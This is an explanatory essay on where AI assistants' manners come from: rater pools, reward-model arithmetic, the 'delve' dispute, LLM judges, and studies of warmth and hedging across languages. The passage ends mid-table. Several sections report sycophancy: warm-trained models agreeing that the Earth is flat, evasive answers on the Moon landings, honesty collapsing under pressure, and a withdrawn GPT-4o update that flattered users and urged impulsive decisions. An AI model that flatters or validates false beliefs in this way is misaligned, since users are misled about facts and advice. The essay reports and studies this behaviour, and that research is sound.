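Users in China, where many people use ChatGPT although the government blocks it, have noticed that it writes in a manner that seems to belong to nobody. WIRED's *ChatGPT Has ‘Goblin’ Mania in the US* reported in May 2026 that the Chinese phrases ChatGPT keeps repeating were driving people there crazy. The most notorious is 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily". The Greek magazine LiFO, in *Το ChatGPT στην Κίνα υπόσχεται να «σε κρατήσει με ασφάλεια»*, compares it to a therapist's slogan used at the wrong moment, such as in an answer about mathematics.

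ChatGPT's phrase "I will catch you" became a joke. Futurism's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* describes a meme that showed ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting for people to fall. index.vn's *ChatGPT’s ‘I will catch you’ line unsettles millions of Chinese users* reports that Zeng Fanyu, a 20-year-old programmer in Chongqing, built a mock software project around the phrase for April Fools' Day, and that ChatGPT used the phrase in its reply when he asked it to write the code.

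WIRED offers translation as one explanation. "I've got you" is short and casual in English, but a close Chinese translation is longer and far more tender. Chinese linguists have also noticed English-like sentence structures, including too many prepositions. The single-manner account predicts this, and "let me know" has the same problem in Russian.

Another of ChatGPT's phrases could not have come from an American manner of speaking. Futurism reports that it also tells users 砍一刀, "help me cut it once", a line from the advertising of Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform. The phrase is local but out of place. The therapeutic phrase could also have a local origin, if the model picked it up from Chinese writing about counselling, but that wouldn't make it suitable for a maths problem.

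Some of the irritation may have nothing to do with culture. English speakers complain about ChatGPT's pet phrases too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Training can reward a phrase that is charming once without teaching the model that repeating it becomes tiresome. The Chinese case also rests on press reports and jokes, which show that many people noticed the phrase but not how often ChatGPT used it.

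### One manner or a patchwork

The strict version of the single-manner account is wrong, because language had a large effect on how assistants handle taarof and a detectable effect on Claude's values, with English near the unenthusiastic end of the range. It is still plausible, as a narrower version, that people who write in English tend to get the same manner wherever they are. This would affect far more people than Britons and Americans, since many people use English at work as a second language.

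The patchwork account does better, but a model that changes its manner between languages hasn't necessarily adapted to their speakers' norms. Gohari Sadr and colleagues compared the models with native speakers and found that Persian prompts brought the models closer to how those speakers behave. Anthropic compared Claude's manner across languages but didn't measure how speakers of those languages talk, so Claude could be warmer in Hindi than in English and still be too cold, or much too warm, for Hindi speakers.

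Uneven training could also make Claude's style vary by language, even without the influence of local norms. In that case, its English answers would be closest to the style Anthropic intended, and its Hindi answers would reflect training that had less effect. Claude's rigor in Russian doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it might come from Russian habits of speech, since Russian has a reputation for direct requests, or from the abundance of Russian text online.

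Japanese would be a better test because there is a great deal of Japanese text, and its conventions of rank and deference differ sharply from those of English. If Claude's manner in Japanese were close to its manner in English, the amount of data would seem to matter more than local norms. If Claude were much more deferential in Japanese, local norms would seem to matter more, provided the judges were native speakers who could tell ordinary honorifics from real deference.

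## How raters, instructions and reward models settle the style

A panel of native speakers could tell Anthropic that Claude's Japanese was too stiff, but not why. An assistant's style comes partly from its raters, who usually get the blame. Training seems to pass their idea of good manners on to users everywhere, and it can turn a modest majority among them into an almost uniform style. But raters often apply norms that somebody else wrote, and sometimes the rater is itself a language model.

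### How a majority becomes a default

Many reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, called its reward *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

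Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a pool of raters compares warm and reserved answers to the bakery owner, all with the same facts. (The numbers are invented.) Of these raters, 70% favour warmth and 30% favour reserve. People are inconsistent, so each rater picks their favourite style only 80% of the time. The share of comparisons that the warm answer wins is

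$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

and the reward gap that produces a 62% win rate is

$$r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{reserved}} = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

The gap would also have been 0.49 if every rater had mildly preferred warmth and picked it 62% of the time. A reward model trained without rater identities therefore can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a sharp disagreement between two groups.

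Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards high rewards. To stop it from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They measure the distance by a quantity called the KL divergence, and a weight β sets how much it counts. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

$$\frac{P(\text{warm})}{P(\text{reserved})} = \frac{P_0(\text{warm})}{P_0(\text{reserved})} \times e^{(r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{reserved}})/\beta}$$

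P<sub>0</sub> is the probability of each style before this stage. If the model starts with an even split and β is 0.1, the odds become e<sup>4.9</sup>, or about 134 to 1, so more than 99% of the answers are warm. The result depends heavily on β:

| KL weight β | Warm answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant would be warm exactly as often as raters voted for warmth. With smaller weights, it uses the majority's preferred style more often than the majority's share of the votes.

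Suppose the company launches the 99% version in a country where the split is reversed, with 30% of users preferring warmth and 70% preferring reserve. Training would lower the share of answers there that match the user's preferred style from 50% to about 30%. In a country with the same split as the raters, it would raise that share from 50% to about 70%. If the raters had come from the first country, the same procedure would have produced an assistant that was reserved 99% of the time.

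Real training is messier than this arithmetic. Developers may stop training well before they reach the best trade-off, and the answers they compare differ in much more than warmth. A reward model also takes the user's message as input, so it could learn to score warmth lower for terse users if raters made that distinction. But switching to direct preference optimisation does not automatically change the arithmetic, because that method is designed to reach the same trade-off.

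### Who the raters are

The best-known description of a rater pool comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up about half of OpenAI's raters, and that many of the raters were between 25 and 34. It describes Anthropic's early pool as largely white. The two companies drew on quite different people, and neither pool resembled the hundreds of millions who now use their products. Nationality is also only a rough guide to what raters like, since people within one country disagree about style.

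Later pools of raters are harder to describe. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, names known communities of raters in Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, but relied on circumstantial evidence to judge whether Nigerian raters had influenced Meta's Llama models. Scale AI, a large supplier of raters, closed its platform Remotasks to Nigerians after Meta released Llama 2 and before it released Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale's workers, in which case Nigerians probably helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

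Chooi had Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer two standard sets of prompts, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Chooi then counted pairs of neighbouring words and measured how closely each model's counts resembled those in collections of Nigerian and American English. The raw models were about equally placed between the two varieties. Training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also came to prefer "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1 moved towards "it's". Chooi connects this with Nigerian schooling, where formal English is a sign of education.

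This is the most direct evidence that raters' own habits reach users, but it is fragile. Meta may have changed many other things between the two models, including the example answers used for fine-tuning. The language samples also differ. The Nigerian one contains only writing, while the phrases that marked the American one included "do you" and "I was", which seem more typical of conversation than of American English in particular. So the comparison may partly measure how formal each model became. Not all young Nigerians avoid contractions, either. Chooi cites a survey at one Nigerian college in which 87% of students used them in their writing.

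### The dispute over "delve"

The claim that African raters taught chatbots their English became popular because ChatGPT used "delve" so often that readers began to treat the word as a sign of machine writing. Hern (2024), writing in the *Guardian*'s *TechScape* column that April, traced the habit to the low-paid workers who trained ChatGPT, and said that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, wondered whether the elaborate greetings and praise in ChatGPT's emails also came from Nigerian raters.

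Others checked the claim about the word against large collections of text:

- Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. They looked for these words in samples of English from many countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. Most of the samples had only about a million words.
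- Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, looked up "delve into" in a much larger collection of online news. It was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top.
- Chooi found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian English as in American English, but the Nigerian figure rests on five occurrences.

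Ugwuanyi's count covers news prose rather than business English, so it doesn't quite refute Hern. The collection also includes articles published after ChatGPT's release, and some of their writers may have used ChatGPT. Still, the burden of proof is on those who blame Nigeria, and Chooi's figures count against them. Llama 2 used "delve" once before training and seven times after, and Llama 3.1 used it twice before and twelve times after. These numbers are tiny, as Chooi says, but the word became more common even in the model that Nigerians probably did not rate.

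The theory has hurt people whose English sounds like a chatbot's. In a post that drew over 17 million views, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. One user suggested that people who grow up where English isn't spoken learn it from writing first, and so use "written-first" words. Ugwuanyi objects to the theory's tone as well as its evidence. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like AI, and Ugwuanyi thinks this repeats the ranking of some Englishes above others that Hern meant to criticise.

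Raters in general may still be partly responsible for the style. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether people like the words that training seems to promote. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, one raw and one trained as an assistant, continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the raw one, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. They then had the trained model write many versions of 50 abstracts, and paired versions with many of the promoted words with versions that had few. They removed any version containing "delve" or another notorious AI word, because people had become suspicious of those.

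Researchers recruited 400 people from countries where companies often hire raters, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After the researchers excluded careless answers, about half the possible ratings remained. Participants chose the version rich in promoted words 52.4% of the time.

That preference is very small, but training can amplify it. By the same calculation as in the bakery example, a KL weight of 0.1 would turn a 52.4 to 47.6 split into one of about 72 to 28. The figure is only illustrative, because the researchers deliberately paired versions that differed a lot. Still, training could plausibly turn a preference too slight for a rater to notice into a habit that millions of readers complain about.

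The experiment can't show that the taste was African, since it included nobody from Europe or North America for comparison. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary. Alternatively, the task may be responsible, because people who skim unfamiliar text may treat impressive words as a quick sign of quality. In that case the style that reaches users isn't anybody's norm, since a rater might choose an abstract with "underscores" in it but never use the word in their own writing.

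Raters and users may also prefer different manners. A rater who compares feedback on a hundred business plans in an afternoon, none of them their own, may favour an opening compliment as a sign of effort. A bakery owner who has to live with the results of the advice might skip over it.

### What raters are told

Raters follow instructions rather than simply reporting their tastes. Coyne sorts well-known projects by the role their instructions and checks imply for raters.

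| Role of the raters | What they supply | Example | Does it matter who they are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers' judgement, applied to new cases | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Only for how well they imitate the developers |
| Evidence | Information about facts, or about what a community thinks | Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless answers | Yes: they need relevant knowledge, or a resemblance to the community |
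| Authority | A decision on the public's behalf | "Jury learning", in which developers choose which groups decide, and in what proportions | Yes: they should be a representative sample |

InstructGPT's researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring raters, they scored applicants' sample answers and tended to reject those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

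Under such a system, a rater in Nairobi or Manila may pass on very little of how people talk there. Suppose she thinks the formal answer to the bakery owner is better, but the American company's guidelines call for a friendly, conversational tone. She will probably choose the warm answer to keep her job. Cameron's call-centre operators, who put their supervisors before the callers, were in much the same position. If the company moved the work to Dublin and kept the guidelines, the style might hardly change.

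Anthropic's 2022 project left more room for the raters' own norms. The company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and didn't remove people for disagreeing. It chose them largely for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, which also favours some ways of writing. Lodoen and Orchard report that Anthropic's raters agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 76% for OpenAI's. More varied standards among Anthropic's raters could explain the difference, but the two groups also did different tasks.

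Most instructions are vague, rather than strict or open. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, a community's standards or their own opinion, and calls the resulting mixture "fragmentation". The vagueness probably matters even more for style, because a company is likely to write far more about medical advice than about whether to praise a business plan before criticising it. Raters' own manners are most likely to shape the answers users see on points the guidelines don't cover.

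Ugwuanyi argues that even neutral-sounding guidelines influence which variety of English raters reward. Raters told to reward correctness and consistency will tend to reward standard English, even if they speak another variety at home, and so help to enforce a norm that ranks their own speech lower. Ugwuanyi reasons about how such instructions work and does not measure what raters did with them, but the argument fits the case of the word "delve", in which critics blamed raters in Africa for a formal written style that schools in many countries teach as good English.

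The raters' role also determines who is responsible for the assistant's style. A company that shows its raters how to judge, and drops those who judge differently, can't fairly tell users in Korea that an international panel chose that style. Coyne compares this to what philosophers call agency laundering, because responsibility seems to pass to the raters while the company keeps control. Coyne proposes breaking the rating task into separate dimensions and deciding the raters' role for each. For example, a developer could ask trained experts whether the bakery's sums are right, and ask people like the bakery owner whether the reply is rude.

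### What the choices reward

Records of raters' choices rarely include their reasons. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to infer those reasons using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. (The site later began to correct its rankings statistically for style.) They asked GPT-4o to explain why the visitor had preferred the winning answer in each of 18,319 English comparisons. It gave two explanations for most choices.

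| Inferred reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Concision | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |

Style clearly mattered a lot in visitors' choices. They cited thoroughness more than twice as often as concision, so an assistant trained on these choices would probably learn to write at length. Politeness and warmth are not among the leading reasons they gave, perhaps because they asked mainly about technical and factual matters. When they asked about literature or art, they cared more about humour and engagement.

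The reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, though people who saw the same pairs of answers usually agreed with them. Chatbot Arena's visitors were also users rather than paid raters, and had no guidelines to follow. The third-place ranking of "accuracy" is still telling. Visitors can see at once whether an answer is clear and detailed, but they often have to look elsewhere to find out whether it is true.

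### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because they are cheaper and faster than people. Some are general assistants prompted to act as judges, and others are reward models trained for the job. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whose values and style these models favour, and whether they can adapt to a particular user.

1. They took 18 combinations of values from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and similar subjects.
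2. They combined each with every possible set of preferences on four aspects of style: long or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold. This made 288 imaginary users.
3. They chose 24 questions that people had really asked chatbots, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each, leaning towards opposite values, and then rewrote both in all 16 combinations of style.
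4. They asked six judges which of two answers a given user would prefer. In some rounds the judges knew the user's values, style preferences or both, and in others they knew nothing about the user.

There were 165,888 comparisons in all. When judges knew nothing about the user, most favoured longer answers, harder vocabulary, and a colder, more formal tone, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise answers. The paper is inconsistent about confident wording. Its results section reports a preference for it only in GPT-4.1 Mini, while its discussion section says that five of the six judges leaned towards long and confident answers. On values, the judges leaned secular and tended to favour self-expression over security.

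The AI judges' preference for cold, formal answers fits Zhao and Hawkins's finding that models praise people more formally than Britons and Americans do, even though people associate these systems with "Great question!" If such judges score the training answers, they could make an assistant more formal than the company or its users asked for.

The judges did better when they had information about the user, but none exceeded 75% accuracy with the full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers kept only conversations that a strong model could judge perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The gap still shows that the judges struggled to pick out those statements from the full profile.

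Ghate and colleagues then had judges choose between answers that matched a user's values and answers that matched her preferred style. For a user who puts family first and likes a warm tone, for example, one answer might be cold but reflect her view of family, while the other is warm but leans away from that view. The judges knew both preferences but had no instructions about which mattered more. On average, they chose the answer in the user's preferred style about 33 percentage points more often than the answer with her preferred values. They still favored style when the researchers gave them equal numbers of statements about style and values.

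The judges were following the style the user had asked for, not imposing their own. The worry is that they treated style as a better sign of fit than opinion. A developer who trained on such judgements might get an assistant that sounded very much like the user's friends but was less good at understanding what she believes. However, the answers were all synthetic and in English, and real users might make the same choice. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech may well care more about the tone than about whether the assistant shares their view of marriage.

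An assistant also doesn't always acquire the biases of its reward model. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined the reward model used to train an assistant called Starling. Across 554 opinion questions about countries, the reward model gave nearly every other country a lower average score than the United States, yet Starling didn't seem to have acquired this bias. Researchers therefore have to examine an assistant's own answers to find out what it learned, because evidence about raters and reward models shows only what its training encouraged.

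### Example answers and English dialects

Fine-tuning on example answers usually comes before any rating, and it can have larger effects than rating does. Ryan and colleagues compared models at successive stages of training using a game in which one player hints at a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses it. They gave the models transcripts from American, Indian and Nigerian players, cut off just before the correct guess, and asked the models to name the word.

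Before they were trained as assistants, the models did badly with American, Nigerian and Indian English alike, and the gap between the dialects was about one percentage point. Training improved accuracy for all three, but most for American English, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. For one model based on Mistral, fine-tuning on example answers raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. The later preference training changed accuracy much less.

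The study used small models that are now several generations old, and it measured understanding rather than manner, so a model that guesses an Indian player's word less often isn't necessarily ruder to Indians. The results are still a reason not to blame raters for everything. In three of the four assistants, GPT-4 supplied the ratings, and most of the gap had appeared before its preferences had any effect. Even a company that recruited a perfectly balanced pool of raters could give them a model that already understood Americans best.

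### How much pretraining decides

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the later training on example answers and ratings, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, the pretrained model can already write like a lawyer, a nurse or a troll, and later training determines which of these styles it uses.

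If that is right, alignment mostly sets a model's style. Gohari Sadr and colleagues' test of taarof offers some support, because the larger models had evidently learned much of the custom from Persian text but weren't using it in English.

Critics, including Nathan Lambert, reply that the hypothesis underrates later training. If a raw model already had the abilities, a little fine-tuning should bring out its best performance, but on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to vague terms such as "knowledge". It proposes measuring how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. In its tests on two open models, later training greatly shortened the programs needed for strong performance. This version of the hypothesis is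 easier to defend because it concerns how accessible an ability is and doesn't require later training to be trivial.

Both sides accept that later training changes style, but they disagree about how much else it changes. For manners, the more useful question is whether later training can fully replace what a model learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it can. It reports that models whose pretraining included more positive writing about AI remained better aligned than others, even after all of them had the same later training on more than two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The experiment tested good and bad behaviour, and politeness may not work the same way. But if habits of style persist similarly, a company can't count on raters to remove them, and raters will have fewer good styles to choose from in a language with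 little pretraining text.

### Written principles

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, consisted of short rules that began "please choose the response that is…". A model applied them to pairs of answers, as a human rater would. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the rules to sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from DeepMind. The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on explanation and judgement than on rules. It lists several Claude models among its authors and states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

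Written principles make a company's choices easier to see, but a person or a model still has to interpret them. Coyne observes that a model bases its understanding of the words on the human writing in its pretraining data. How the designers' principles affect users therefore depends on how other people have used those words.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with national averages. The questions were chosen because countries disagree about them. The closest matches were Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came fourteenth, and Pakistan and Libya were among the least similar. This is further evidence against calling Claude simply American, although the questions were about values such as religion and tolerance, not about manners.

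On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. Pourdavood describes such positions as ones that no human population holds, but any single person with a firm opinion may also fall outside the range, because a country's average can't reach 10 out of 10 unless everyone there answers 10. Claude answered like one of the many people with strong liberal views.

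The study also can't show how much the constitution contributed, because it didn't include an otherwise identical model trained without one. Earlier researchers found broadly similar leanings in GPT models, which have no such constitution. The study tested Claude models from 2025, before the current constitution appeared.

The paper tested Claude with requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. In some versions, the user mentioned writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Egypt and Nigeria. Naming a country barely changed Claude's position or how directly Claude stated it, so Claude was not matching how people there give advice. Its directness varied much more by topic, and was greater on questions it treated as more settled. Claude gave a clear, one-sided recommendation in 80% of its answers about gender and family, but in only 13% of those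 about contested moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, where it usually set out several views before leaning towards one.

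## Whether style can change while substance stays the same

The four answers to the bakery owner were written to name the same two faults. An assistant that has learned to be warm writes its own answer and might leave one out. Even if it names both, the owner might worry less than she would after reading the blunt version. So a change of style can alter what the assistant asserts, or what the user believes even when the assertions stay the same. Anthropic's example of identical business plans discussed in Hindi and Russian could involve either effect. Treating style as an adjustable setting depends on both effects being rare, or at least easy to prevent.

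### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how warmth training affects what models assert. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

1. They collected 1,617 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers.
2. GPT-4o rewrote every answer to sound warmer, under instructions to preserve all the facts.
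3. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.
4. They put the same questions to the original models and the warm versions, and GPT-4o marked the replies. In some rounds the user also mentioned a feeling, stated a false belief, or did both.

In one example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model expresses sympathy about the user's mood and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

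| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average | 7.4 |
| Average when the user expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| Average when the user stated a false belief | 11 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so the warm models' error rates were about 60% higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above its own average.)

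Some of the warm answers were evasive rather than plainly false. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) quotes one such answer to a question about whether the Moon landings were real. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model replied that it was important to acknowledge that opinions differed.

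The researchers then looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap by less than half a point.

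In the most informative control, the researchers trained cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with concise and emotionally neutral answers. Depending on the model and condition, errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. This supports the adjustable-setting view, because developers can change a model's manner considerably without making it less accurate, though they can't assume that making it warmer will be as harmless. Warm system prompts, which are closer to how ChatGPT's default personality works, also raised errors, but by less and not as consistently.

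The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions to GPT-4o, which had to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate their feelings, reassure them, say "we", and use contractions and a relaxed, informal style. The results therefore concern warmth that combines intimacy, comfort and informality. They may not apply to the warmth of a good hotel receptionist, who doesn't pretend to be a friend and is free to tell guests that they have the wrong date.

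### Was it the warmth or the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage came from training on conversations. Chatty, multi-turn conversations prepare a model poorly for short factual questions, so training on them might make it worse at those questions whatever the tone. To test this, the researchers built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained each of three small models on it twice, once with warm answers and once with the original ones.

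Training on either version lowered the models' scores on tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine. Averaged across the three models and these tests, scores fell by 6.3 points after training on the original answers and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the drop.

Both results can be right, because the studies differed in ways that may explain why the cold models did so well. The cold models had 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found their smallest model the most fragile. GPT-4o had rewritten the cold answers, whereas the unaltered ones came from an older ChatGPT, which may have made them worse training data. Shi and colleagues also tested medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for the tactful evasion in the answer about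 the Moon.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the opposing side more than their title suggests. They assembled 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, to remove the earlier mismatch between the two. GPT-4o wrote one set of uniformly warm answers and another whose tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. Trivia scores barely changed with either set, but the results for honesty were different. The researchers measured honesty by finding out what a model believed and then checking whether it contradicted that belief under pressure.

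| Model | Honest before training | After warm training | After training with tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models became less honest after warm training and did better when the tone varied. They could still answer correctly but were less likely to maintain those answers, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models did especially badly when a user stated a false belief. No version of this material was written without a deliberate tone, so the table can't show how much the training itself reduced honesty.

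Shi and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant doesn't have to be warm about everything. When they prompted GPT-4o mini to be warm at all times, its trivia score dropped from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got the best trivia score of any prompt they tried. But the effects of prompts were inconsistent. Telling Llama to be warm at all times raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65% and halved its medical reasoning score.

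### Separating warmth from flattery

Some researchers have looked for the connection inside a model. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, worked mostly with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over examples of a trait such as warmth, did the same for examples without it, and took the difference as the direction of that trait. Adding some of it while the model is running pushes the answers that way:

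$$x' = x + \alpha\,(\bar{a} - \bar{b})$$

Here *x* is the model's current list of numbers, *ā* and *b̄* are the averages with and without the trait, and α sets the strength of the push.

The directions for warmth and sycophancy overlapped. Before any adjustment, the model chose the sycophantic option in 85% of test questions and the warm option in 61.5%. Pushing it away from sycophancy cut sycophantic choices to 46%, but warm choices also fell, to 26.5%. When the researchers pushed towards warmth at the same time, warm choices recovered only to 30%. They then transformed the numbers so that each push didn't change the other trait's coordinate. Warm choices rose to about 43%, and sycophantic choices were at 51.5%.

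So the traits are partly separable, at least in this old model, but reducing sycophancy also removed some of the warmth. Pushing towards warmth alone left sycophancy at 84.5%, where it had little room to rise, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether adding warmth makes a model more sycophantic.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A menu for choosing the assistant's tone could have fixed the flattery, but the other behaviours changed the substance of the advice, as when someone asks whether to quit their job tonight and is told that they should.

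OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later explained, in a passage the blogger Willison highlighted, that the GPT-4o update had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

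OpenAI changed several things together in this episode and describes none of them as a change of tone, so the episode doesn't prove that a friendly tone makes a model dishonest, though people often cite it as proof. The friendliness and the dishonesty seem more likely to share a cause. People click thumbs-up for answers that please them, and an answer can please through its manner, its content or both. A developer who trains on approval therefore can't expect only the manner to change.

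### The same answer in a warmer tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects users when the content of its answers is fixed. In the study, 199 people received six difficult questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress in Champawat, India, but the chatbot sometimes said it was a mosquito. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

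Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and emojis in the middle, and an offer to explore the topic together at the end. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots, and some never checked at all. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a related finding from a Penn State study, that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more even when it gave them misinformation.

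Warmth can also help people complete a task. In Derner and colleagues' experiment with NAVI, the chatbot that gave directions to an embassy, users of the friendly version were more satisfied and tended to succeed more often than users of the direct one. The friendly version also repeated instructions to people who seemed confused, so its tone may not be the reason for these results. People who had written directions and no chatbot did best.

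The two experiments are compatible. An encouraging guide is useful when its directions are right, as NAVI's were, and Yazan and colleagues found the harm when the chatbot was wrong. Nobody knows in advance which answers will be wrong, so a developer can't offer warmth only when it is safe.

### What "I think" means in another language

Hedges are harder still to separate from content because they can express real doubt. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 questions in each of five languages and say how certain they were. Raters classed GPT-4o's expressions of certainty as weak, moderate or strong. In Japanese, 59% were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match what linguists have reported about human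 speakers, so GPT-4o had learned something about local habits.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each language paired with English. Each participant saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. For each question, they saw only the opening of the model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Since the same people read both languages, differences between readers can't explain the results.

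People relied more on phrases expressing every level of confidence in Japanese than in English, including weak ones, so GPT-4o's frequent Japanese hedges were less of a warning than they seemed. Confident phrases were also riskier in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues estimated this risk by multiplying how often people relied on a confident answer by how often such an answer was wrong.

| Language | People relied on confident answers | GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | Estimated risk |
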